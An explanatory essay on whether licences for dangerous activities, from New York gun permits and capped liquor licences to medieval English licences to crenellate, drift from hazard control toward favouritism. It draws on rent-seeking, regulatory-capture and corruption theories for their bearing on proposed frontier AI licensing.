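# Do licences for dangerous activities become rewards for favoured applicants? Historical and modern evidence, and its bearing on frontier AI licensing

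## What does a licence for a dangerous activity do, and what would count as drift?

A licence, or permit, is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. Governments require licences to carry a handgun, sell spirits, practise surgery or market a medicine, usually for safety, so that an official can check who wants to do the dangerous thing, and how, before anyone does it. A licence is also worth money or standing to whoever gets it, so officials can hand it out as a favour. How often they do so matters for the proposals before Congress in 2026 to license frontier AI models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, so its makers cannot list in advance everything people will use it for.

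The License Division of the New York City Police Department has used the same power in both ways. In December 2019 it refused a man's application to carry a handgun for business. He sued and lost. The judges in *Matter of Sanicola v City of New York* (New York Appellate Division, 2024) cited several police complaints, reports of domestic violence, orders of protection against him, and his lack of candour and of concern for other people's safety. None of the complaints had led to a conviction or involved a gun, but the judges held that the police were entitled to consider them.

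A few years earlier, officers in the same division had been selling approvals. Alex Lichtenstein, a former leader of a neighbourhood patrol in Brooklyn, set up a business in 2013 that charged clients $10,000 to $16,000 for each gun licence application, and he paid a sergeant in the division up to $1,000 a time. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the officers skipped the required checks and approved at least one person with a felony conviction and others with histories of domestic violence, whom the department would otherwise have turned down. A federal judge sentenced Lichtenstein to 32 months in prison in March 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that a police official who had approved many applications from Lichtenstein and other paid fixers got 18 months.

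Prosecutors alleged in *Brooklyn Man Arrested For Bribery In Connection With NYPD* (2016) that in 2013 the division had licensed a man to carry a gun at all times, although he had been named in at least four domestic violence complaints, including one for threatening to kill someone. On paper, he looked about as dangerous as the man the division refused in 2019. His file was among those that investigators tied to Lichtenstein or the sergeant.

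### A ban with exceptions

A licence is a form of permit, which *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines as an agency's permission, authorised by statute and open to review by a court, to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit. The paper places permits on a range from exemption, where nobody needs permission, to prohibition, where nobody can get it. With a "general permit", near the exemption end, the agency studies a whole class of activity once, then lets everyone in the class go ahead unless it finds a reason to stop them. With a "specific permit", near the prohibition end, nobody may start until the agency has examined that applicant's own case and, often, negotiated the terms.

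Specific permits are slow and expensive. Biber and Ruhl think they are worthwhile mainly where the possible harm or benefit is large and an agency can improve the outcome by fitting the terms to the case. The more dangerous the activity, then, the stronger the reason to let officials judge applicants one at a time, but doing so also gives officials the opportunity to trade approval for money or favours.

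Three terms describe how officials use that power. *Hazard control* means granting, refusing or attaching conditions to a licence according to the harm the applicant's activity might do to others. The 2019 refusal is an example. *Patronage* means granting benefits in return for loyalty, service or support. Lichtenstein paid cash, so his case was plain bribery and prosecutors could charge it. A licence for a political ally may involve no payment, which makes it much harder for outsiders to spot. *Drift* is a change over time in which licensing decisions depend less on hazard and more on who the applicant is or what the applicant gives, whether cash or loyalty.

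### Where the value comes from

A licence screens by keeping some people out, which makes it valuable to those who hold it. Economists use the term *rent* for the extra income or advantage that a holder enjoys because others cannot enter. *Rent-seeking* is spending money or effort to obtain a rent instead of producing something of value.

Rents are easiest to see under a *numerical cap*, a fixed limit on how many licences exist, whatever the number of safe applicants. Idaho allows each city two liquor licences plus one for every 1,500 residents. *Liquor Licensing in Idaho* (Spalding, Reed and Dillon, 2025) reports that licences the state had issued for $750 sometimes reached $350,000 on the resale market. A 2023 law now bars holders of new licences from selling, leasing or transferring them, and lets holders of older ones sell or transfer them once. States adopted such caps after Prohibition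 mainly to limit heavy drinking and crime. The research that Spalding and colleagues review gives that aim some support, because areas dense with alcohol outlets have more crime, more road accidents and worse health. The same caps also make existing licences more valuable, and licensees keep up a political presence to defend them.

A large rent does not prove favouritism, though, because a licence awarded by lottery can carry one too. Florida also caps liquor licences, and creates one new licence for every 7,500 residents that a county gains. The state regulator, Florida DBPR (2025), offered 52 in that year's random drawing. Entry costs $100, and a winner may be able to sell the licence for $75,000 to $500,000, depending on the county, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2023).

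A rent can also arise without a cap. Paperwork, legal fees and data collection cost a small applicant nearly as much as a large one, and Biber and Ruhl point out that renewing a permit is usually far easier than getting the first. An *incumbent*, meaning a firm or practitioner already licensed or established in the activity, may therefore come to like a demanding licence, even if officials administer it honestly.

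When incumbents act on that liking, the usual charge is *regulatory capture*, meaning that the regulated industry, by its own efforts, steers regulation toward its interest and away from the public's. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a high standard for proving it. Whoever alleges capture should first describe what the public interest required, specifically enough that the description could be shown to be wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Profit alone is not enough, since an industry may gain by accident or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. The Idaho evidence therefore raises the question of capture without settling it, because licensees gain from the cap and campaign for it, but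 there are also public health reasons to keep it.

Capture and patronage can occur together. Capture requires pressure from the industry to begin, but an official can start patronage alone by letting it be known that friends get favourable treatment.

### Who must get a licence, and who may

How much an official can favour an applicant depends on how much discretion the law allows. Officials may refuse a *discretionary licence* to someone who meets every published requirement, but they must grant a *rule-based licence* to anyone who does. In American gun law, these are called "may issue" and "shall issue" licences. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association, Inc. v. Bruen* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court majority counted 43 states where officials had to issue a licence to carry a concealed handgun to anyone who qualified, and six states, plus the District of Columbia, where they could still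 refuse.

New York was one of the six. An applicant who wanted to carry a gun for self-defence had to show a special need, beyond that of the general community, and state courts upheld a refusal if the officer had any rational basis for it. Two law-abiding men challenged the rule after officials denied them unrestricted licences because they faced no particular threat. The Court struck down the special-need requirement. The judges who upheld the 2019 refusal therefore agreed with the applicant that failure to show a special need could no longer count against him, and they relied on his character alone.

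A statute's wording doesn't always show how officials apply it. Delaware's law gave officials discretion, yet by June of fiscal year 2022 they had processed 5,680 applications and renewals and refused only 112, about 2%. The U.S. Supreme Court counted Delaware among the 43 for that reason.

### Four tests

Whether officials in a given system really practise hazard control is a matter of evidence, and four questions get at it:

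- Are refused applicants more dangerous than accepted ones?
- Do the conditions attached to a licence concern the hazard?
- Do connections predict approval among equally safe applicants?
- Does harm fall?

Comparing the danger posed by refused and accepted applicants requires a measure from before the decision, such as a criminal record, because refused applicants can't cause harm under a licence they don't have. The refusal rate is a poor substitute. Delaware's 2% could be due to a lax licensing office, but it could just as well be due to people with bad records not applying because they expect to be refused.

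Conditions are simpler to check, since officials usually write them down. Oregon has no cap on liquor licences and relies partly on mandatory training, in which servers learn to recognise drunk customers and check identification. Those conditions concern the hazard, unlike, say, a requirement to hire an official's relative. New York's special-need rule is harder to classify. A safe applicant could fail it, which suggests that it had little to do with hazard, but a defender could reply that fewer guns in public means less harm whoever carries them, and any cap could be defended in the same way.

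Checking whether connections predict approval is the most direct test of favouritism, and probably the hardest to run. The comparison has to hold safety constant, because well-connected applicants may also be safer. An old firm may win more approvals than a new one because it has a good record, or merely because it compiled most of the necessary information the last time it applied. It is reasonable to suspect favouritism only when connected firms are approved more often than equally safe firms without connections. To check this, a researcher needs to know the connections of rejected applicants as well as approved ones.

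A fall in harm is good evidence that licensing protects the public, but weak evidence about how officials choose among applicants. If a cap halves the number of bars in a town, drunk driving may drop even if every licence went to a friend of the governor. Honest officials can also fail to reduce accidents if the test they apply has no bearing on danger.

### Drift, favour from the start, and both at once

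Drift is a change over time, so evidence of favouritism at a single point in time cannot establish it. Different histories can produce the same evidence. Officials may have begun by refusing dangerous applicants and only later come to reward favoured ones, which is drift. The licence may instead have been a favour from the start, with safety as a pretext or an afterthought. Or it may have both screened out some danger and enriched its holders throughout, with little change in the balance between the two.

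Scholars have often failed to distinguish licences that became favours from licences that were favours from the start. Carpenter and Moss trace part of this confusion to the economist George Stigler, who held that one should infer a regulation's true purpose from its actual effects. On that reasoning, a licence that yields a rent today must always have been meant to yield one, and the possibility that it once did something else is dismissed without checking the archives. They complain that some scholars who say industry captured American broadcast regulation at its birth have looked only briefly at the historical record. Telling the two kinds of licence apart requires evidence of how officials decided the early applications.

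The mixed pattern resembles what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which special interests reduce a regulation's benefits but the public is still better off than with no regulation. In strong capture, the damage is so great that the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced entirely. Carpenter and Moss suspect that some weak capture exists almost everywhere, and Idaho's liquor cap seems a plausible example of it.

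The remedy depends on the licence's history. If its control of hazards has weakened, reformers can look for the cause and try to fix it. If the licence was always a favour, there is no earlier hazard control to restore. If it both controls hazards and rewards favoured applicants, abolishing it would end the protection along with the favouritism, which may do more harm than good.

### Why the famous cases mislead

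Lichtenstein boasted on tape that he had obtained about 150 licences. The New York division received about 5,000 applications a year, so his licences would account for roughly one application in a hundred over the three years or so that his scheme ran. The true share of bought approvals was higher because other fixers were also paying. Even so, the case is much better evidence that such an office can go wrong than of how often it does.

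Ordinary approvals are less visible than scandals, because they leave little more than a filed form, while scandals lead to indictments, trials and press releases. Agencies at every level of American government issue permits by the million, but Biber and Ruhl observe in The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State* that scholars have paid them very little attention. Delaware's uneventful record, for example, appears in the Supreme Court's opinion as part of a footnote.

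In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to try to abolish the new federal railroad commission. Olney argued that the commission could be made useful to the railroads and would lean further toward their view as it aged. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the matter predicted capture.

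Trials can also understate favouritism, because favouritism that works leaves no more trace than honest routine. Lichtenstein was arrested only because an officer he tried to bribe in 2016 reported him. The refusals in the law reports are a selection too, since they involve only applicants who cared enough to sue, and the results vary. In *Matter of Stallard v New York City Police Dept* (2025), the New York Appellate Division, which had upheld the refusal of 2019, sent a different refusal, based on three domestic violence incidents, back to the police to reconsider. Neither trials nor lawsuits can yield a rate of favouritism. Estimating one requires all the applications to an office, or a fair sample of them.

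## Why might a permit turn into a favour?

Scholars disagree about who turns a licence into a favour. Some blame the applicants, who will spend money to get anything valuable. Others blame established firms that want to keep rivals out, or officials who can sell permits. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has shown that large, old firms can also have an advantage without favouritism, so the advantage alone doesn't prove that regulators favoured them.

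### The cost of competing

In the 1960s most economists thought that monopolies and tariffs did little damage. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* gives the best-known estimate, by Arnold Harberger, which put the loss from monopoly in the United States at about 0.1% of national output. Such estimates counted the purchases that high prices discouraged but left out the extra money customers paid the monopolist, because the monopolist gained what the customers lost.

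Tullock, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008), argued that this missed most of the harm. Theft also just moves property between people, but thieves put time and tools into stealing, householders put money into locks, and none of it produces anything. Firms will likewise use up real resources trying to win a monopoly or a tariff.

In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), Anne Krueger, the economist who named rent-seeking, described three ways in which governments shared out a limited number of import licences. Where officials allotted licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms had reason to build capacity they didn't need. Where officials divided licences among everyone who applied, too many small importers set up in business. Where officials used their own judgement, firms could also spend money to influence them, by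 moving to the capital, hiring officials' relatives or paying bribes. Only the third method invites favouritism, but all three waste resources, so a fixed formula doesn't stop rent-seeking while the number of licences stays limited.

Krueger argued that bribes lead people to compete for the official's job, so a bribe is not just a transfer from the firm to the official. People stay longer in education to qualify, or go without work while they wait for a post.

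She estimated that rents of all kinds came to 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, about 70% of it from import licences. For Turkey in 1968, she used prices for a sample of goods covering about a tenth of imports. The goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and fees, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a 50% markup, she valued the licences at 1,404 million. Extended to all imports, that implied rents of about 15% of national output.

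Those figures measure the rent from licences, and Krueger needed a further step to work out how much was wasted. In her model people can farm, distribute imports or chase licences, and they leave farming until the average income of distributors and licence-chasers together has fallen to the farm wage. If *w* is that wage, *D* the number of distributors, *C* the number of chasers and *I* the total income from distribution, people stop moving when *I* = *w*(*D* + *C*). The rent is whatever distributors earn above the farm wage, *I* − *wD*, which equals *wC*. The chasers could have earned the same amount by farming, so the waste equals the rent. This result depends on open competition, and Krueger acknowledged that it was very hard to observe how competitive rent-seeking was.

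### Twenty applicants, five permits

Suppose 20 firms want to run a hazardous process and all are safe. The government issues five permits a year, and each brings its holder $10 million more than the firm could earn elsewhere. The total rent is $50 million a year.

If no firm has an advantage, each has a 5-in-20 chance of a $10 million permit, which is worth $2.5 million on average. A firm that doesn't mind risk would spend up to that amount on lobbyists, consultants and trips to the capital. If all 20 spend that much, the total is $50 million, the entire rent. The five winners each finish $7.5 million ahead, the 15 losers are each down $2.5 million, and the firms as a group have gained nothing. The public hasn't gained any safety either, since every applicant was already safe. If the permits lasted for ever, the firms would compete once for a much larger prize. At an interest rate of 5%,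 $10 million a year is worth $200 million today, so the five permits together would be worth $1 billion.

The $50 million is best read as an upper limit, because favours can be cheap. Lichtenstein, for instance, paid the New York police sergeant at most a tenth of what he charged clients for a gun licence.

Open favouritism can cut the spending too. If everyone knows that five friends of the minister will get the permits, the other 15 firms have no reason to compete. Krueger thought that any government restricting entry must either limit who competes, which visibly favours one group, or let everyone compete, which wastes more resources. A lottery with one free entry per firm would avoid both problems, but the five winners would still collect $50 million a year. An auction would send most of that money to the treasury.

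Suppose instead that there is no cap, only a safety test, and all 20 firms pass. If they compete hard enough, prices fall until the extra $10 million disappears. With no rent to fight over, spending on influence drops from as much as $50 million to roughly nothing. The firms still have to pay for the test. If it costs $500,000 each, they spend $10 million in total, but this money buys information about safety.

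But removing the cap makes serious accidents more likely, because there are now 20 operators instead of five. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident in a given year, the expected number of accidents rises from 0.005 a year to 0.02. A cap can improve safety when harm depends on how many people do the dangerous activity, as the research on bars suggests. The test also creates a new temptation to bribery, since an unsafe twenty-first firm would pay well for a false pass.

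Krueger's analysis also suggests why licences might turn into favours over time. If a country grows richer while the number of licences stays fixed, each licence becomes more valuable. An official who was honest when a licence was worth little may, 20 years later and under the same rules, face offers that are much harder to refuse.

### Industries that ask for regulation

Tullock and Krueger mostly took the restriction as given and studied the competition that followed. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler asked where restrictions come from and argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit.

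Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, because new firms would enter to share a cash subsidy, whereas control over entry keeps them out. This was his explanation for why American oil refiners got limits on imports instead of cash. By his figures, the limits cost consumers $5 billion a year or more, although the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Voters let this happen because each of them loses too little to make it worth finding out and objecting.

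Stigler's best evidence on safety rules concerns trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, and damage to roads was a respectable reason to do so. But Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, and just 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways. A loaded truck wears out a road equally fast in both cases. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried goods over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks. For four-wheeled trucks, limits were also clearly looser where more of the roads had good surfaces, which suggests that legislators had mixed motives and cared about the roads as well.

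Stigler's test of occupational licensing gave weaker results. He checked whether states licensed 11 occupations earlier where the workers were more numerous or more concentrated in large cities, and so better able to organise. More than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he said the results were not robust. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, which seems fair, because he showed only that industries sometimes get the rules they want, not that they usually do.

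Stigler had little to say about people who want a restriction for honest reasons. Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, wrote about them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). The title comes from laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut their competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a public reason to support laws that also make money for the bootleggers.

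Yandle came to this view after reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s. He had expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that many already knew it, and that some companies feared he would get rid of costly rules. He concluded that regulators were trying to minimise their own mistakes, the work of enforcement and friction with legislators. A simple, uniform rule helps with all three, even when it costs the public more. One such rule made petrochemical plants cut emissions from every chimney by the same percentage, although a single target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for much less money.

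An alliance of this kind can produce a licence that both controls a hazard and enriches its holders from the start. A profiteer's support for a law is therefore poor evidence against it. Sunday closing laws, for example, may reduce drinking no matter who lobbied for them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his own theory crude. It gives no way to tell, for instance, whether the Baptists would have won alone.

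### Officials with something to sell

In these accounts, the push for favours comes mostly from outside government, but an official can also start the exchange. Shleifer and Vishny (1993) argue in *Corruption* that the level of corruption depends largely on how government is structured, and that corruption is extremely high where a weak government can't control its agencies. This is clearest when an applicant needs consent from several officials who don't coordinate.

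Suppose there are 20 applicants again, but no cap, and the value of a permit is spread evenly among them from almost nothing to almost $10 million. A single corrupt official who controls all the permits does best by charging $5 million. Ten applicants pay, and he collects $50 million. If three officials must each consent, and each sets the bribe that is best for himself given what the other two charge, they settle at $2.5 million each. An applicant then has to pay $7.5 million, only five can afford it, and the officials collect $37.5 million between them, less than the single official did. The total price is higher because an official who raises his bribe keeps all the extra money, while the other two bear part of the loss when applicants give up.

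Bribes fall if applicants can instead choose among several offices that can each issue the whole permit. An office that asks for a bribe loses applicants to offices that ask for less, so bribes for permits that applicants qualify for may eventually disappear.

Requiring consent from several offices raises the total cost of bribes compared with letting applicants choose an office, but it also screens out more unsafe applicants. Suppose that each office honestly catches 90% of unsafe applicants, and that the offices' mistakes are independent. If three offices must all agree, an unsafe applicant gets through one time in 1,000. If the applicant can try all three and needs only one approval, that rises to 27%. Corruption makes a choice of offices riskier still, because an unsafe applicant will look for the laxest office, and an office that earns money from approvals has a reason to be lax.

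Shleifer and Vishny also argue that bribery distorts an economy far more than taxation because it is illegal and must be kept secret. The need for secrecy gives a corrupt licensing official a reason to deal with people he already trusts. Bribery may then begin to look like patronage, with the same few applicants winning every time.

### An advantage without a favour

The success of well-placed firms doesn't prove any of these theories, even though they all predict it. Fixed costs alone can put large firms ahead, even under a useful safety rule. The economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of having to prove that a new drug is safe and effective, as described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

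Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, went further by assuming that firms had no political influence at all and that paperwork cost them nothing extra. In his mathematical model, a regulator watches test results on a new drug and decides at each moment whether to approve it or wait. Waiting keeps the drug from patients who want it, but approving a harmful drug too early damages the regulator's reputation for protecting the public, which a recall can't repair. The best policy is to approve the drug once its estimated danger falls below a threshold. This threshold is strict at first, when more testing could still teach the regulator a lot, and loosens as uncertainty shrinks.

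The regulator's uncertainty after testing for a time *t* is

S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

where *s* is the uncertainty at the start and σ² measures how noisy the tests are. Part of a product's danger comes from the product itself and part from how careful its maker is. The regulator already knows roughly how careful a familiar firm is, so *s* is smaller. Say that *s* is 1 for a familiar firm and 2 for a newcomer, and that σ² is 1. Uncertainty about the familiar firm's product falls to 0.5 after one unit of testing, while the newcomer's product needs one and a half. The familiar firm can expect quicker approval although the regulator doesn't favour it.

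Even a familiar firm with a worse safety record than average can win approval sooner than an unknown one, if the record isn't too bad or approval comes early enough in testing. Carpenter derives a second advantage from pressure by patients, who press hardest when they have no treatment. The first drug for a disease is therefore approved faster than later ones, including better ones. Large firms benefit from this too, because they have the capital to enter new fields early.

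A model can show only that this is possible. This one assumes that the regulator guards its reputation for safety and that firms submit products at a steady rate however strict the regulator is. Historical evidence is needed to show whether drug regulators have behaved this way. Carpenter also notes that such advantages could add to the effects of capture where both exist.

Even so, the result means that a test for favouritism should compare connected and unconnected applicants who are equally safe and have applied equally often before, because the connected ones may simply be better known to the office. Drift towards favouritism also becomes harder to identify. Regular applicants become more familiar as a licensing system ages, so their advantage over newcomers may grow even if officials still judge only the danger.

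### Telling the explanations apart

Since several theories predict that incumbents will do well, the useful evidence is whatever only one of them predicts.

| Theory | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Tullock and Krueger | Losers as well as winners spend heavily, and spending rises with the value of a permit even when honest officials follow a formula. |
| Stigler | Established firms campaign for limits on entry and prefer them to a cash subsidy that newcomers could share. |
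| Yandle | A restriction weakens when it stops being profitable to its commercial backers, although the moral case for it hasn't changed. |
| Shleifer and Vishny | The total bribe rises with the number of officials who can each block a permit, and falls when applicants can choose between offices. |
| Carpenter | Familiar firms get faster approval without lobbying or paying, sometimes despite a poor safety record. |

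The treatment of small firms sometimes helps show whether favouritism comes from political influence or from familiarity with the regulator. Under the oil import programme, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest got 3.8%. Stigler's theory could explain this difference, because small firms are numerous and have more influence in politics than in the market. Familiarity with the regulator would be an unlikely explanation.

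The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust in American factories once they complied with it. He presumed that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss, whose standard of proof for capture requires deliberate action by the industry, reply that rules also survive through inertia, public support and the difficulty of changing American law. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence of what the firms wanted and did.

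Few cases meet the standard. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry, comes closest. Stigler wrote that it had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Even in that case, they question whether anyone has proved that the airlines' actions caused the policy. They accept that such a demanding test may miss some real capture, but think false accusations are currently the more common mistake.

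The other half of their standard, a departure from the public interest, is harder to apply. Engstrom (2013) observes that any claim of capture depends on a difficult judgement about what policy would have been without it. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that researchers could infer the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed. This works well if officials have bent a sound law, because a researcher can compare their decisions with the law's stated purpose. It doesn't work if an industry obtained the law itself, which Stigler thought happened often.

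## Did medieval licences to fortify control fortification?

Historians disagree about whether one of England's oldest licences ever had a safety purpose. From about 1200 until 1589, the Crown granted "licences to crenellate", which allowed people to add battlements (notched parapets) to houses, abbeys and towns. A lord behind strong walls could defy the Crown or rob his neighbours, but it is not clear that the Crown used the licences to prevent this.

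The king granted most licences. A few came from the bishop of Durham, the earl of Chester and the duke of Lancaster, who governed their own territories with royal powers. A royal licence usually took the form of letters patent, an open letter under the king's seal, and clerks copied the text onto parchment rolls.

In July 1482 Edward IV granted Edmund Bedingfeld, an esquire (the rank below a knight), a licence to fortify his manor at Oxburgh in Norfolk, citing his "good and gracious services". Bedingfeld could build stone walls and towers "at his will and pleasure", with battlements and openings for dropping things on attackers. The licence did not limit the height of the walls or the number of armed men behind them. The king also pardoned Bedingfeld for any offence he had already committed by building such walls, and granted him a Friday market with its tolls and a court. The only condition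 protecting other people was that the market not harm other markets nearby.

### Restraint or compliment?

D. J. Cathcart King, who compiled a standard catalogue of English castles, held the older view that licences restrained dangerous lords. Coulson (2017), in *Specimens of Freedom to Crenellate by Licence*, quotes him as saying that the king had "negative control" over new castles because builders needed a licence. Cathcart King thought this control had worked very well. From the reign of Stephen (1135–54) onwards, he could think of only one permanent castle built for a purpose hostile to the Crown, which was Dunstanburgh in Northumberland.

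Dunstanburgh is an awkward exception, because it had a licence. Its owner, Thomas, earl of Lancaster, was Edward II's cousin and most powerful opponent, and so the lord the king had most reason to stop. According to Gatehouse, an online catalogue of medieval fortifications, quarrying for the castle began without a licence in May 1313, and the king granted one in August 1315, after much of the building work.

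Charles Coulson, who led the revision of the older view, considered licences "honorific not restrictive". He saw battlements as a sign of noble rank, to which a licence added the king's personal compliment. An applicant could get one just by asking, but most castle-builders didn't bother. Coulson's *Freedom to Crenellate by Licence* (1994) challenged the ideas that castles were mainly military and that kings must therefore have licensed them reluctantly.

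Coulson also had an explanation for the shortage of hostile castles. Lords had founded most English castles soon after the Norman Conquest of 1066, so a king who wanted to restrain them would have needed to regulate additions to old castles more than new castles. Cost was another restraint. A castle was little use in a rebellion without soldiers, and by one estimate a garrison of 12 men cost over £200 a year, more than most knights' income.

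### What the surviving licences show

The fullest published count of these licences is by Philip Davis, an amateur historian who runs the Gatehouse catalogue. In *English Licences to Crenellate* (2007), he found good evidence for 433 royal grants, or little more than one a year, including a few that only confirmed older ones. Edward III made 152 of them between 1327 and 1377. The total could be low because kings were strict, or equally because few people applied.

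Unlicensed buildings are better evidence. In 1415 someone, possibly acting for Henry V, listed 114 fortifications in Northumberland, and Davis found licences for only 23. Most of the fortifications were built after 1300, well after licensing began. The Crown evidently knew about dozens of unlicensed fortifications and left them standing.

Lost records can't easily explain this. If all 114 had once had licences, four out of five of those licences must have disappeared, yet the royal rolls are largely complete after 1200, with a few gaps such as 1238–40. Some licences are certainly missing. For example, an order to prepare one for the castles of Brougham and Pendragon survives, but the licence itself is not on the rolls.

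A more serious objection is that Northumberland bordered Scotland, so the king may have tolerated walls there that he would have stopped in Kent. Some writers have suggested that he dropped the requirement in the north after a battle against the Scots in 1346, although the historian Andy King rejects this. But people built without licences in the south too. At Dartmouth, in Devon, a merchant named John Corp got a licence in 1402 for what was probably a small artillery tower at the harbour mouth. John Hawley built a larger fort on the opposite side at the same time, in response to the same royal inquiry, without a licence.

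The national proportion of fortified houses with licences is harder to establish. Davis first estimated that 39% of fortified manor houses had one, but he withdrew the figure in *Licences to Crenellate* (2009) because his catalogue had counted every licensed house as fortified, but an unlicensed house only if some author had described it that way. Using some counties' online records, he then estimated that a licence accompanied the building or rebuilding of only 5–10% of the gentry's moated houses. This estimate is rough, but even a much higher figure would be inconsistent with the idea that everyone needed permission.

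Kings revoked only four or possibly five licences, about 1% of the total. We can infer little from this about how strict they were, because an office that examined applicants carefully would also have had few licences to revoke. Refusals would be much better evidence, but the rolls record what the king granted, so they would normally omit the men he turned down. The evidence that kings seldom refused is therefore indirect. Coulson found very few royal orders forbidding fortification after about 1232, and he told Davis that nobody vetted applicants and that officials seldom checked them.

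Davis asked why so few people got licences if they were cheap and anyone could have one. There were about five times as many market grants over the same period. He suspected that the gentry, a small group who knew one another, did some informal vetting of their own, so unsuitable people may never have applied, as perhaps with Delaware's gun licences. A simpler explanation is that people had more reason to seek a market, which brought in tolls, than a licence to crenellate, which brought in no income.

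Only seven licences mention a fee or fine, and the sums ranged from half a mark (6 shillings and 8 pence) to 20 shillings. Davis values half a mark at a few hundred pounds in today's money, barely enough to cover the parchment, silk, wax and clerks' time. The Crown was clearly not selling licences to raise revenue. Applicants may still have paid a courtier to put their request to the king, and such payments would not appear on the rolls. Low fees are also consistent with patronage, since the Crown could grant licences as favours without charging for them.

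About 245 licences give the recipient's rank or job. Clergy received 96 of them, knights 57, earls 18 and dukes four, and Davis thinks that most recipients of unknown rank were also knights. Many of the knights' houses were small and could have had only token defences. The licences don't look like a system for controlling the greatest lords, although some of those lords may have expected a refusal and never asked. One who did ask, Humphrey de Bohun, earl of Hereford, got permission in December 1347 to fortify ten manors at once. Hollwey, in *A pandemic and some missing castles!*, describes this as the most that any noble ever received at one time.

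### Did the king's friends do better?

Davis then read the biographies of as many recipients as he could and sorted the licences by likely motive. The categories overlap because one licence could serve several purposes.

| Likely factor | Davis's count |
|---|---|
| Particular royal favour | about 150 properties |
| Reward for political service | at least 130 properties |
| Reward for military service | at least 85 properties |
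| Doubts about ownership or inheritance | at least 77 properties |
| Favour from a lord other than the king | at least 24 licences |
| Real concern about defence, including against thieves | 20 licences |
| Neighbours' worries | at least 19 properties |

Many royal ministers received licences, including 14 of the 87 men who served as chancellor between 1199 and 1617 and 12 of the 99 treasurers. A physician to the queen and the royal children also received one in 1350, soon after the Black Death.

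These figures suggest patronage but don't measure it. As Davis points out, almost all the gentry did some work for the king, so nearly any licence can look like a reward for service. Ministers also had the money to build new houses and knew how to apply for licences. Nobody has a list of failed applicants that could be used to separate these explanations.

### Evidence of real control

Kings did sometimes act against fortifications, most forcefully after civil wars. During the war between Stephen and his cousin Matilda, both sides built castles, which some clerics called "adulterine". Later writers took the word to mean unlicensed. Coulson objects that there were no true licences until the reign of John, which began in 1199, so nobody could have broken a rule requiring one. Davis argues that the castles were tainted because people had built and used them in a rebellion.

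Henry II, who succeeded Stephen in 1154, announced that he would get rid of these castles. One chronicler put the number destroyed at 375, but more recent regional studies suggest that this is too high and that owners abandoned many of the castles. Demolition after a war deals with a danger that everyone has already seen, whereas a licensing official has to judge the danger in advance.

Something similar happened after 1216, when Henry III became king at nine, during another civil war. The men who governed for him, William Marshal and then Hubert de Burgh, reversed wartime seizures and stopped provocative building in sensitive places. Coulson accepts that this was real control, which he regards as an effort to keep the peace after a war. He notes that it partly targeted "small men" who fortified above their station.

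The best examples of licences used to control a hazard come from the early 1260s, when Henry III was quarrelling with his barons. He allowed Robert de St John and Roger de St John to build only wooden fences, while half a dozen royalists got the usual permission for stone walls. Roger's licence also required him to stay faithful to the king. Davis presumes that Henry suspected both men of siding with the barons. Roger did become a leading rebel, and he died fighting against the king's side at the battle of Evesham.

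These licences are hard to classify as patronage or hazard control, because the danger was rebellion and the king's friends were less likely to rebel. A king who let a loyal man build a stone wall, but allowed only a fence to a man whose loyalty he doubted, could have been rewarding a friend, reducing the risk of rebellion, or both.

Two years later Henry could no longer be careful. The rebels had defeated him at the battle of Lewes, and in August 1264 he had to accept their peace terms. Eight days later one of their leaders, John de Eyvill, received a licence. Licensing could not restrain men like Eyvill, or the earl of Lancaster at Dunstanburgh, who got permission when they were most dangerous and were strong enough to demand it.

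Neighbours occasionally won a restriction as well. In 1293 Hugh de Frene got a licence for Moccas, in Herefordshire, on condition that his wall was no more than 10 feet high. He seems to have ignored the limit, and the sheriff was ordered to seize the castle, but the family kept it for many years, probably after paying a fine. Davis wrote in 2007 that there was no evidence whatever that licences were a central control on mighty lords. That was too strong, and his later article, which describes the St John licences, accepts that royal suspicion shaped a tiny number of licences.

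The 12 pardons among the royal grants, such as Oxburgh's, also give the older view some support, since a pardon implies an offence. Cathcart King discussed one from 1383, for which Thomas Hungerford paid one mark, and concluded that the authorities could hardly have been very angry about a "technical offence". Davis goes further and argues that a pardon could itself be an honour. William Paulet received one for a coastal fort from Edward VI's regency council, on which he sat, and he could presumably have left out the word "pardon" if it had embarrassed him. The pardons are probably best explained by a royal claim to control fortification that survived in legal language but that officials seldom enforced.

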